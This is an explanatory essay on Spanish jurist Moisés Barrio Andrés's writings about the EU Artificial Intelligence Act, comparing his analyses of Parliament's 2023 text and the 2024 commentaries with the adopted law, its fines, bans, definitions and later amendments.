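# Moisés Barrio Andrés on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

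## The author, the AI Act and the early case for binding law

Moisés Barrio Andrés is a Spanish jurist who specialises in the law of digital technology. He is counsel (*letrado*) to the Council of State, which advises Spain's government on legal questions, and a professor of digital law. Abogacía Española, the website of the Spanish bar, credits him with sixteen books of his own, a postgraduate programme in legal technology at the Complutense University of Madrid, and advisory work on digital regulation for several states and the European Union. He also edited two collective books on the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, including *Comentarios al Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). He writes as a public lawyer and often returns to the question of who has the authority to make a rule and who answers for breaking it.

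### From robot law to AI law

Barrio Andrés worked on internet law and then robot law before turning to artificial intelligence. Caballero Trenado (2019), in *Reseña*, a book review for a Colombian law journal, describes his monographs on internet law (2017) and the Internet of Things (2018) as the groundwork for *Derecho de los Robots* ("Robot Law"), a ten-chapter volume that he edited in 2018. She calls it the first of its kind in Spanish. Other people wrote most of it, including Juan Gómez-Riesco on civil liability and Elena Domínguez on criminal law. Barrio Andrés's own chapter argued that robot law should be treated as a separate branch of law. Consorseguros' *Robotics and the law* reports that the chapter defines a robot as a mechanical object that perceives its surroundings, processes what it perceives and acts on the world. Barrio Andrés adopted three properties from the American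 scholar Ryan Calo that set robots apart from earlier technology: they have bodies, behave unpredictably and have a social effect on the people around them.

Barrio Andrés took the argument to policymakers in *Robótica, inteligencia artificial y Derecho* (2018), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank. He argued that lawmakers who regulate early can influence how designers build a technology before it reaches the market. With clear rules, firms would also know where their liability begins, and buyers would have a reason to trust the product. His precedents were labour law and environmental law, each of which had become its own discipline. He named three risks that traditional liability rules handle badly: decisions AI agents make on their own, close cooperation between people and machines, and systems that depend on other systems in the cloud.

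The paper included AI systems in its concept of a robot, and Barrio Andrés distinguished robots from ordinary software by their capacity to do physical damage. This approach fits the EU's later rules poorly, because much of what they class as high-risk is software that has no physical contact with people, such as programs that sort job applications or score credit.

By June 2020 he had turned to that kind of software. In *Retos y desafíos del Estado algorítmico de Derecho*, Barrio Andrés (2020) described how Arkansas replaced nurses' home visits in 2016 with an algorithm that set the weekly hours of care for disabled residents. The algorithm caused serious harm, though no robot was involved. It recorded a person with an amputated foot as having no foot problems, and it gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Neither the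 officials nor the vendor could fix it, and a judge barred the state from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Spanish writers call it the RIA. Because it is a regulation and not a directive, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state without first being turned into national law. Member states must still provide authorities to supervise it, which in Spain include AESIA, a new agency in A Coruña. Most duties fall on *providers*, who develop an AI system or model (or have it developed) and market it under their own name. *Deployers*, who use a system in a professional capacity, have lighter duties.

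The law follows a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for riskier uses. The European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | What the law does | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Bans the practice | Software that reads employees' emotions at work |
| High | Allows the system only under strict requirements, among them risk assessment, good data, activity logs and human oversight | Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter |
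| Transparency | Obliges firms to tell people what they are dealing with | A customer-service chatbot |
| Minimal or none | Adds no specific duty | A spam filter |

General-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots, have separate rules. One such model can draft a letter, mark an exam or screen job candidates, so it does not fit in a single row of the table. The AI Act therefore places duties on the model's provider, mainly concerning transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable or most widely used models, which may carry "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce that risk.

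The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 and announced it in *Una Europa Adaptada a la Era Digital* (2021) as the first legal framework on AI anywhere. The European Parliament approved its amendments in 2023, and the EU adopted the law in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages. The first eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the rest followed on 2 August 2026.

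An amending regulation, the "AI Omnibus", took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys. It also added a ninth ban, effective from December 2026, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

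### The case against leaving it to ethics

Barrio Andrés (2021) gave the fullest early statement of his position, an argument for a law on AI, in *Towards legal regulation of artificial intelligence*, published in the Mexican law journal *Revista IUS*. He submitted the article on 24 January 2020 and the journal accepted it on 9 November 2020, more than five months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, although the cover date makes it appear to follow the proposal. He evidently revised it between submission and acceptance, since it covers the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which floated a legal framework for AI, and three parliamentary resolutions of October 2020.

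Most of the article surveys four jurisdictions, and Barrio Andrés found no binding general law on AI in any of them. The EU had come closest. Its data protection regulation, the GDPR, already gave people some rights against automated decisions, and an expert group had issued ethics guidelines in April 2019 with seven requirements for trustworthy systems. He still judged the EU's regulatory agenda to be at a "nascent stage". The White House wanted US leadership in AI and fewer regulatory barriers. The US bill he thought most relevant, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of April 2019, would have made companies audit their systems for bias under Federal Trade Commission oversight, but it had not become law. Japan had produced ethical recommendations after a public debate that he admired.

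China interested Barrio Andrés because its State Council had promised in 2017 to have the first AI laws in place by 2025, and because Chinese institutions were seeking influence over international standards. He cites the researcher Jeffrey Ding on a new international standards committee for AI, which had a Huawei director as its chair and held its first meeting in Beijing. Ding thought AI might be the first technology in which China set the world's standards.

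Companies had meanwhile started writing rules for themselves. Six American technology firms founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to develop best practices, and the AI company DeepMind set up an ethics unit in 2017. Barrio Andrés considers such initiatives valuable but insufficient. A firm can ignore a voluntary rule it finds inconvenient and gain an advantage over firms that comply. Small and medium-sized developers also had no part in these initiatives. If every large company had its own code, he argues, it would be like each citizen writing their own laws. He says lawmakers should listen to companies because they know the technology, but companies are unelected and badly placed to judge democratic and legal risks.

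Barrio Andrés bases his case for binding law on a distinction from legal theory. Ethical rules bind in the "internal forum", the conscience, while legal rules bind in the external forum, where a breach leads to liability, fines or prison. He adds that the penalty for an ethical breach is sin and possibly eternal punishment, which does little to deter a corporation.

The argument about legitimacy is the best part of the article, but some of the evidence around it is weaker. Barrio Andrés cites the 2008 financial crisis as proof of what self-regulation leads to, but banks already had supervisors and statutory capital rules, so the crisis is at least as much evidence against poor regulation as against no regulation. He says the big Chinese firms stay out of voluntary schemes, though his own survey links Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to the Beijing AI Principles of May 2019. He also writes that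 an official who refuses parole or awards a scholarship must give legal reasons and that no such rules exist for AI. That is overstated for Europe, because the GDPR includes rights to human intervention and to contest an automated decision, which he describes a few pages earlier.

Barrio Andrés would prefer an international framework under the United Nations, but would settle for one under the EU, which had already created one for privacy. He cites two organisations to show that rules across borders are feasible: the European Medicines Agency, which sets pharmaceutical standards for many countries, and ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names. The agency is a fair precedent, but ICANN is a private non-profit corporation and so fits poorly with his claim that only states have the mandate to make rules. The EU framework was the realistic option from the start, because his survey gives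 little reason to expect a UN agreement. One of the two leading powers wanted fewer barriers, and the other wanted to write the standards.

### Binding law, or a risk-based law?

The points about legitimacy, enforcement and fair competition don't establish what the binding law should contain. They would support the AI Act, but they would equally support a liability code, a licensing agency or a short statute requiring reasons for automated decisions. Barrio Andrés never argues that a CV sorter should face heavier duties than a spam filter. The term "high risk" appears in the *Revista IUS* article only where he describes the White Paper and a parliamentary resolution on liability. The idea came from the EU institutions. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence* page, EU leaders asked the Commission in October 2020 for a clear and objective definition of high-risk systems.

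Only some of his examples match what the AI Act eventually regulated. Parole and scholarships resemble uses on its high-risk list, which covers law enforcement and access to education. Autonomous weapons, the gravest case he mentions, fall outside the AI Act because it exempts military uses. The first gap he identifies, who pays when an AI system causes damage, also falls largely outside it. The AI Act regulates what providers and deployers must do beforehand and leaves compensation to other law. Suarez Puga (2026) notes in *¿Regular Para Innovar?* that the Commission was working on a separate directive on civil liability for AI but abandoned it. In a 2024 article for the Spanish law journal Teoría & Derecho, Barrio Andrés still listed civil liability among the legally unresolved questions about robots.

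In his June 2020 paper on public administration, Barrio Andrés comes closer to defending risk tiers. He explains that the White Paper ties duties to risk so that intervention stays proportionate and does not hold back growth. That is the right argument for a risk-based law, since most AI is harmless and supervisors have limited time, but he is reporting the Commission's reasoning and does not test it against an alternative. He himself recommends that public bodies should buy automated systems only after someone has verified and certified them. This looks much like the AI Act's treatment of high-risk systems, which must meet their requirements before they go on sale. However, his rule applies only when the user is the state, and it covers simple decision trees as well as machine learning.

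The early work makes a case for binding law in general, which could be risk-based but does not have to be.

### Can an early law last?

The Spanish legal magazine Economist & Jurist quotes Barrio Andrés as saying that it is utterly false that regulation kills innovation and that regulation is not why Europe lacks technology giants. Critics of EU technology law tend to argue first that it harms innovation, and Suarez Puga writes of a regulatory zeal that has now reached AI.

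A harder problem for him is that a legislature regulating a young technology has to guess what it will become, and binding rules are slower to correct than guidelines. His own work shows how quickly such guesses date. In 2018 the debate was about physical robots and whether the most advanced of them should have legal personality, a status the AI Act does not create. He also warns in the *Revista IUS* article that any exhaustive study of AI policy would soon be out of date, an awkward concession for someone calling for statutes.

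Barrio Andrés wrote in 2018 that the legal framework for robots needs continuous updating, because a rule that protects one right can have unexpected effects on another, and because society's values change along with its technology. He also thought that waiting was dangerous, because without general rules, courts improvise from extreme cases and legislators act in haste or anger after something has gone wrong.

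The AI Omnibus is the first real test of that answer. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), describes it as the first formal set of amendments since the AI Act was adopted, and it came less than two years after the Act entered into force. Even so, the content of the amendments suggests that the rules were late more than obsolete. They keep the risk-based approach and mainly adjust deadlines and the powers of supervisors, according to *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission attributes the delay to the need for technical standards and other support tools, which companies were still waiting for. The amendments took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, which is quick by EU standards, although a change that mostly gives companies more time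 is probably easier to pass than one that gives them new duties.

General-purpose models are the better evidence for the objection. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and had no separate rules for models without one. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the negotiations were still open, so the Parliament could add duties for "foundation models" to its 2023 text. Barrio Andrés had warned in *Revista IUS* that the longer states waited, the harder AI would be to manage. If the EU had legislated as fast as he wanted, the law would have been finished before ChatGPT's release, without separate rules for general-purpose models.

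## The 2023 analysis of the Parliament's text

By the summer of 2023 the EU was negotiating the kind of law that Barrio Andrés had called for, so he could comment on specific articles. The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Five weeks later, Barrio Andrés (2023) explained Parliament's changes in *Novedades en la tramitación del próximo Reglamento europeo de inteligencia artificial*, a six-page paper for the Elcano Royal Institute.

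Parliament's position consisted of more than 750 amendments to the Commission's 2021 draft. It still had to agree on a common text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, in talks called trilogues. Much of what Barrio Andrés described changed or disappeared during those talks.

He was writing about related subjects at the time. In the footnotes he cites his 2022 article in *El Cronista del Estado Social y Democrático de Derecho* on the origin and concept of AI, and a 2023 article in *Diario La Ley* on ChatGPT and the legal professions. The bibliography of *Análisis de la propuesta de Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial* lists another *Diario La Ley* article, from September 2023, on AESIA.

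### Deployers, definitions and principles

Barrio Andrés overstates the change when he writes that the law would "now" bind deployers as well as providers, because the Commission's draft already covered deployers under the name "users". The amendments that the European Parliament (2024) published in the Official Journal replace "user" with "deployer" and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. Parliament's actual additions to the article on scope included importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives, whom he also mentions. The adopted law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), includes all of them and keeps the word "deployer". It is a better word because, in ordinary speech, "user" could mean either a bank that runs a credit-scoring system or the customer it scores.

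He also expected the law to have "universal" effect, as the GDPR had, because it would apply to any system sold or put into service in the EU, wherever it came from. He was right about the legal scope, but that doesn't determine whether other countries copy the rules or companies follow them worldwide. *Inteligencia artificial (i)* (Arnal and Jorge Ricart, 2023), a paper written for the same institute less than three months later, described a smaller "Brussels effect", as that kind of influence is usually called.

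Parliament added several definitions, including "foundation model", "significant risk", "deep fake" and "regulatory sandbox". Barrio Andrés thought they were good for legal certainty on the whole, but he wanted some of them worded more neutrally so that they would not become obsolete. He gave no examples, but "deep fake" is a plausible one, since Parliament's definition mentioned "machine learning and deep learning" and the adopted version names no technique. "Foundation model" is another, since the adopted Act refers to general-purpose AI models instead.

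The reservation was sound and deserved more than half a sentence. His own examples show how imprecise the term was. He classes ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Bard and LLaMA as foundation models, but only LLaMA is a model. The other three are products built on models, and a law that places some duties on models and others on systems has to distinguish the two.

He calls the six principles for all AI systems a "very significant" novelty and links them to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They were:

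- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

These are the seven requirements in the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, except accountability. Under Parliament's Article 4a, companies had to make their "best efforts" to follow them, and the article expressly created no new obligations. Barrio Andrés mentions neither qualification, which is odd because he had argued in *Revista IUS* that ethical rules bind only the conscience.

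The final AI Act did not keep the principles, which were Article 4a in the Parliament's text, as an article. The guidelines now appear mainly in its preamble, which isn't binding. Since the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 4a has been a rule on using sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias.

### Foundation models and generative AI

Barrio Andrés reports that the Parliament's text set duties for foundation models on transparency, energy efficiency, quality and risk management, and entry in a European register. He describes these duties as "specific and complete". The final AI Act kept rules for such models, in a reworked form, as its chapter on general-purpose models.

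Parliament set three more requirements for generative AI, with different outcomes. The duty to disclose that content is AI-generated remains in Article 50, under which providers must mark synthetic output so that machines can detect it, and deployers must label deep fakes. Providers whose generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the amended text. The duty to publish a summary of copyrighted training data was also kept, and broadened to cover training content in general.

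The third requirement, to design systems so that they do not generate illegal content, was dropped. The European Parliament and Council restored a much narrower version in the 2026 amendments, in the ninth ban, which concerns non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems made to produce such material and any system that foreseeably and repeatedly does so, unless its provider has taken reasonable precautions such as training it to refuse or filtering its output.

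### Prohibited practices

Barrio Andrés noted that the bans had caused controversy, and he listed four of Parliament's. All four came out of the negotiations narrower.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public, such as live facial recognition | Total ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, stopping grave threats and locating suspects in listed serious crimes |
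| Remote biometric identification from recorded footage | Ban, except for a specific serious crime and with a judge's prior authorisation | No ban; a high-risk use, with authorisation for targeted police searches |
| Predicting whether a person will offend | Ban for criminal and administrative offences, where the prediction rests on profiling, personality, location or past crimes | Ban for criminal offences only, where the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
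| Inferring emotions | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |

The police gained most from the changes made to Parliament's text before the law was adopted. In 2021 the Commission had proposed banning live biometric identification only for law enforcement, with three exceptions. Parliament removed the exceptions and extended the ban to everyone, so a shopping centre could not have scanned visitors' faces to identify them either. The adopted law returns to the Commission's design, but police may use the technology to find suspects only for listed crimes punishable by at least four years in prison, rather than crimes punishable by at least three.

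Some of Parliament's changes that he left out lasted better. Its ban on the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases is in the AI Act almost unchanged. The Act also keeps Parliament's extension of the social scoring ban from public authorities to private companies. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023), a summary for the law journal eucrim, includes another ban that Barrio Andrés omitted, on systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics such as ethnicity or religion. The adopted version covers only systems that use biometric data to deduce a closed list of traits, including race, political opinions and sexual orientation.

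### The high-risk list and individual rights

Barrio Andrés illustrates the longer high-risk list with the systems that large social networks use to recommend content. Parliament's entry covered the very largest platforms' recommendations of posts by other users, but it was left out of the AI Act. Under the 2026 amendments, the assessment of AI built into such platforms starts with the risk assessments and audits already required by the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Other additions were included in the AI Act, such as AI intended to assess people for life or health insurance, detect cheating in exams or influence how people vote.

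He does not mention that Parliament also weakened the effect of the list. Under the Commission's draft, every system on it was high-risk. Parliament required that the system also pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk could notify the supervisor, which had three months to object. The AI Act keeps a version of this exemption, under which the provider documents its own assessment and registers the system.

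Barrio Andrés also reports stricter requirements for the systems that stay on the list. The people who oversee them would have to know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 14 of the adopted law includes that point. On innovation, Parliament wanted to oblige member states to promote AI research with social and environmental benefits, such as tools for people with disabilities. The adopted law only encourages this in its preamble, though it requires regulatory sandboxes.

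Barrio Andrés considered the right to complain to a supervisor "especially relevant" and compared it to the one in the GDPR. The final Act kept this right in a weaker form. According to Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, which reproduces the official wording, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement may complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. Parliament's text would have required the authority to reach a decision, and would have let the complainant go to court if it did not.

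Parliament's text also included a right to an explanation of decisions made with high-risk systems, and the AI Act has one in Article 86. Barrio Andrés does not mention this right, although he had complained in *Revista IUS* that AI lacked such a rule.

### The fines

For banned practices, Parliament proposed fines of up to €40 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year, whichever is higher. The adopted AI Act sets the maximum at €35 million or 7%. Authorities can set a lower fine, as the compliance site Agent Liability EU points out.

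The reduction in the fixed amount from €40 million to €35 million lowers the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below about €571 million, the point at which 7% of turnover reaches €40 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 7% is only €21 million, so the fixed amount applies. Its maximum fine would have been €40 million under Parliament's text and is €35 million under the adopted one, or nearly 12% of its turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is 7%, or €140 million, under both texts. Under the adopted law, small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the fixed amount and 7% of turnover, but a company with a turnover of €300 million is normally too big to qualify.

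Barrio Andrés reports this top tier correctly but gets the middle ones wrong. He writes that fines of up to €20 million or 4%, and of up to €10 million or 2%, apply to breaches of Articles 5, 10 and 13. In the European Parliament's text, the €20 million tier covers breaches of Article 10, on data quality, and Article 13, on the information that deployers receive. The €10 million tier covers breaches of all duties except those in Articles 5, 10 and 13, and he treats these exceptions as the offences. On his account, a banned practice would fall into three tiers, and a breach of Article 14, on human oversight, would carry no fine.

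The table shows the correct tiers and the maximum fines for the two companies.

| Breach | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted AI Act | Company with €300m: Parliament / adopted | Company with €2bn: Parliament / adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €40m or 7% | €35m or 7% | €40m / €35m | €140m / €140m |
| Data quality; information for deployers | €20m or 4% | €15m or 3% | €20m / €15m | €80m / €60m |
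| Most other duties | €10m or 2% | €15m or 3% | €10m / €15m | €40m / €60m |
| Misleading information to authorities | €5m or 1% | €7.5m or 1% | €5m / €7.5m | €20m / €20m |

The error also obscures that Parliament raised the maximum fine for banned practices, which was €30 million or 6% of turnover in the Commission's draft, and lowered most of the others. The maximum for poor data fell from 6% of turnover to 4%, and the maximum for most other duties fell from 4% to 2%. The adopted AI Act sets higher maximum fines for those other duties than Parliament wanted.

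Barrio Andrés also points out a clause that would have stopped providers from using contracts to pass fines and legal costs on to their business partners. The adopted article on penalties has no such clause.

### "Prudent, considered and proportionate"

In his conclusions, Barrio Andrés calls the amended text "prudente, meditada y proporcionada" (prudent, considered and proportionate). He says it is centred on people and meant to balance regulation and innovation, but he is more critical of enforcement.

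Under the EU's proportionality test, a measure must suit its aim and go no further than the aim requires. Barrio Andrés offers one argument relevant to this test, which is that the law takes a risk-based approach. That is a good reason to approve of the law's structure, but it doesn't show that any particular practice should be banned. He doesn't, for instance, compare a ban with a strict licensing scheme or estimate the cost of compliance.

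In his introduction, Barrio Andrés lists better police protection, the identification of criminals and the prediction of tax fraud among the benefits of AI for the state. Parliament's text would have forbidden the police to use live facial recognition even to find a missing child or prevent a terrorist attack. Its ban on predicting administrative offences could have reached software that profiles individual taxpayers. Both bans may still be justified, and Barrio Andrés mentions two serious reasons for them, mass surveillance and the danger of mistaking innocent people for criminals. But he needed to weigh these reasons against the benefits he lists, and he does not, so he asserts proportionality on the most disputed part of the text without arguing for it.

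Barrio Andrés overlooked the significant-risk condition and misreported the lower fines for ordinary breaches. Both provisions made the law less burdensome for companies, and either would have supported his verdict on the rest of the text better than his general remark about balance. A six-page briefing does, however, have little room for a full legal test.

### The forecast

Barrio Andrés expected the EU to approve the final text "in principle" before the end of 2023, while Spain held the Council's rotating presidency. National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* (2023) also expected a final version by then. According to eucrim (2023), the presidency itself had the more modest aim of reaching a political agreement by the end of the year.

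Spain achieved that with three weeks to spare. Negotiators reached a provisional deal close to midnight on 8 December, after a record three-day meeting, according to PwC's *El Reglamento de IA, cada vez más cerca* (2023). Formal approval came almost five months after the date he gave. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council did so on 21 May, according to European Sources Online's timeline.

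Barrio Andrés also correctly predicted that the negotiators would disagree about the high-risk list and biometric identification. The final text differs from Parliament's position on both.

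## The adopted text and the 2024 books

The law that came out of the trilogues has 113 articles and thirteen annexes, and lawyers had to start advising on it before any court had interpreted it. Barrio Andrés edited two books for them in 2024. The shorter, *El Reglamento Europeo de Inteligencia Artificial*, has 220 pages. *Book review of Moisés Barrio Andrés (dir.)* (Kubica, 2024) reports that Barrio Andrés wanted to explain the Act simply and give readers something to use until there was scholarship and case law.

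| Chapter | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| I | Moisés Barrio Andrés | Definition of AI, the Act's aims and scope, levels of risk |
| II | Luis Míguez Macho and Marcos Torres Carlos | Prohibited practices and high-risk systems |
| III | Carmen Muñoz García | General-purpose models and lower-risk systems |
| IV | Vanessa Jiménez Serranía | Support for innovation, and governance |
| V | Margarita Castilla Barea | Monitoring of systems after their release |
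| VI | Joaquín Delgado Martín | Penalties |

Kubica calls the book essential, though she teaches at the Complutense University, as Muñoz García does, and most of her review is summary.

The longer book is the *Comentarios*, which Barrio Andrés directed for the publisher LA LEY. It runs to more than a thousand pages and follows each article of the Act with a commentary. The contributors include law professors, practising lawyers and two property registrars. He also wrote a twenty-page chapter on the Act's origins, purpose and regulatory approach for *Avances en el desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial*, a multi-author book published by Marcial Pons.

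### What counts as an AI system

Barrio Andrés's main criticism of the adopted text concerns the definition of an AI system. Most of the Act does not apply to software outside this definition, so the boundary matters to anyone who sells a program that sorts or scores people.

He makes two objections to the definition, according to Kubica. It does not say how much autonomy a system needs, and he wants guidance on the minimum. It also describes the system as "designed to" operate with autonomy, so whether a product counts as AI could depend on what its maker intended rather than what it does. He prefers the OECD's definition because it is based on how a system works in practice.

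| Element | AI Act, Article 3(1) | OECD, as revised in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | A separate sentence notes that AI systems differ in their autonomy |
| Adaptiveness | The system "may" adapt after deployment | The same separate sentence notes that systems differ in this too |
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
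| Inference | The system infers from its input how to generate outputs | The same |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence their surroundings | The same |

The AI Act's definition of an AI system is almost identical to the OECD's because the EU adapted the OECD's text. Neither definition sets a minimum level of autonomy. The OECD definition avoids this problem because it treats autonomy as something that varies between AI systems, whereas the AI Act makes autonomy part of the test for what counts as an AI system.

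In July 2023 Barrio Andrés correctly described the Parliament's definition as aligned with the OECD's. Both the Parliament's text and the OECD's original 2019 definition included the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped "designed to" in November 2023, but the EU kept it. In 2024 he objects to those words and prefers the OECD's definition, although they came from the OECD's own 2019 text.

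A credit-scoring tool shows how much the objections matter. If a bank's analysts write the rules, with 20 points for a permanent job and a deduction for each missed payment, and a program adds up the total, the tool is probably not an AI system under the Act. The Act's preamble excludes software that only executes rules written by people. If a program instead works out the weights from records of past loans, and a loan officer reads the score and decides whether to lend, the tool infers, but it is less obvious that it has any autonomy.

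The Commission answered that question in its guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025. A system is autonomous enough if it produces an output by itself, even when people type in the data. Only systems that need full manual involvement are excluded. The second tool therefore qualifies. Barrio Andrés has the guidance he asked for, but the threshold is so low that the autonomy requirement now excludes very little.

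The answer also greatly weakens his second objection. A vendor might design the tool to advise loan officers, and the bank might then let it reject applicants automatically. The vendor's intention doesn't affect whether the tool is an AI system, because the advisory version already was one. Intention would matter only if a product designed to have no autonomy had some anyway, and such products must be rare.

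Inference is now the harder part of the test. The guidelines exclude some systems that merely improve or speed up established optimisation methods, and they mention linear and logistic regression as examples. Logistic regression is also a standard technique in credit scoring, so a bank could try to argue that its scorer is not AI, though the argument looks weak for a tool that ranks people. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the Act.

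Intention matters much more at the next step, when a company works out whether its AI system is high-risk. The Act lists as high-risk those systems "intended to be used" to assess people's creditworthiness, and it takes the intended purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Product-safety law commonly works this way. Article 25 closes a loophole by placing the provider's duties on any company that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use.

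Loan applicants have some protection whatever the definition covers. José López Calvo, who wrote the commentary on Article 10, cites the Court of Justice's *Schufa* judgment of December 2023. The court held that a probability score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender follows it in practice. That rule could also cover the analysts' hand-written points system. López Calvo overstates the ban, however, when he writes that the AI Act prohibits AI based on scoring. The Act bans social scoring but allows credit scoring as a high-risk use.

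### The high-risk requirements

Under Article 8, a high-risk system must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 in a way that takes account of its purpose and the state of the art.

| Article | Requirement | What it means for a credit scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | The provider checks, for example, whether the tool wrongly rejects people with short credit histories |
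| 10 | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | The provider compares its loan records with the people who will apply |
| 11 | Keep technical documentation | The provider records how it built and tested the model |
| 12 | Log events automatically | Staff can trace how the system operated when it produced a disputed score |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions | The bank learns how accurate the score is and where it is unreliable |
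| 14 | Allow human oversight | A loan officer can overrule the score or stop the system |
| 15 | Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The tool resists attempts to corrupt its training data |

Article 9 comes closest to setting out a method. The provider must identify the risks of normal use, estimate the risks of both normal use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns once the system is on the market, and take measures to address the risks. It should remove a risk through design where feasible, control what remains, and inform or train the deployer. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it set beforehand. José Luis Domínguez Álvarez, an administrative lawyer at Salamanca, compares this process to the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The duty covers only risks that design or technical information can reasonably reduce,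 and the provider may accept some residual risk.

López Calvo illustrates the data rules in Article 10 with examples. A system that predicts court rulings should not learn from judgments based on repealed laws. ImageNet, a large collection of pictures used to train image-recognition systems, took 45% of its images from the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population.

The registrars Jimena Campuzano Gómez-Acebo and Jesús Sieira Gil note that the Act rarely specifies which events to log. The exception is remote biometric identification, which has a minimum list that includes the time of each use and the database searched. The registrars suggest logging failed logins, communication errors and user activity, and argue that the system should also raise an alert when something goes wrong. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

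Fernando Llano Alonso, a legal philosopher at Seville, illustrates human oversight with the grading of British school pupils in 2020, when the pandemic stopped exams and an algorithm set the grades instead. It gave many pupils lower grades than their teachers had predicted and favoured private schools over state schools in poor areas. The government backed down within four days. The case is a good example of harm, but it also shows the limits of Article 14, because a supervisor who looked at one pupil's grade could not have seen a bias that appeared only across thousands of grades. The data checks in Article 10 and the testing in Article 9 would have been more likely to catch it.

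María Concepción Campos Acuña points out that the transparency in Article 13 is for deployers, not the people they assess. A rejected applicant has to rely on other provisions, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86. Campos Acuña also doubts whether companies and public bodies have staff who can check what a provider tells them. This is a fair worry, since a bank that cannot understand the instructions cannot supervise the system.

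In the shorter book, Míguez Macho and Torres Carlos are generally positive about this part of the Act. Kubica reports that they consider the requirements "reasonable given the current state of technology" and consistent with international ethical norms. But they complain that readers cannot easily tell which regime applies in critical cases or when an independent body has to assess a system before sale.

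The second half of that complaint is well founded. Providers of most systems on the high-risk list, including credit-scoring systems, carry out the assessment themselves. Outside assessment is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed it under other laws. Yet the commentary on Article 8 in the *Comentarios* describes high-risk systems in general as subject to independent assessment. A specialist made this mistake in a legal commentary, so a small software company can make it too.

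### The rules for general-purpose models

Articles 51 to 56 contain the rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must publish a summary of the model's training content, have a copyright policy, and document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk. Providers from outside the EU generally need a representative inside it.

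Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. They must report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

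6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴

That is just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the figure rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies. The provider can try to rebut it, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria in an annex.

In her chapter, Muñoz García traces these rules to the arrival of ChatGPT. According to Kubica, Muñoz García treats the classification of models by risk as decisive and highly values codes of practice, which let providers show compliance and make their duties more uniform. The codes matter because Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks but doesn't specify which risks to look for or how much reduction is enough. Kubica misleadingly introduces the chapter as a move to lower levels of risk, since the models fall outside the Act's four risk levels and providers of the most capable ones have some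 of its heaviest duties.

### Drafting errors

Castilla Barea is the sharpest critic in the shorter book. She finds the Act unclear and repetitive, sees no good reason for parts of its structure, and regrets that its preamble lacks the examples usually found in those of EU laws. She argues that more time would have produced a much better text.

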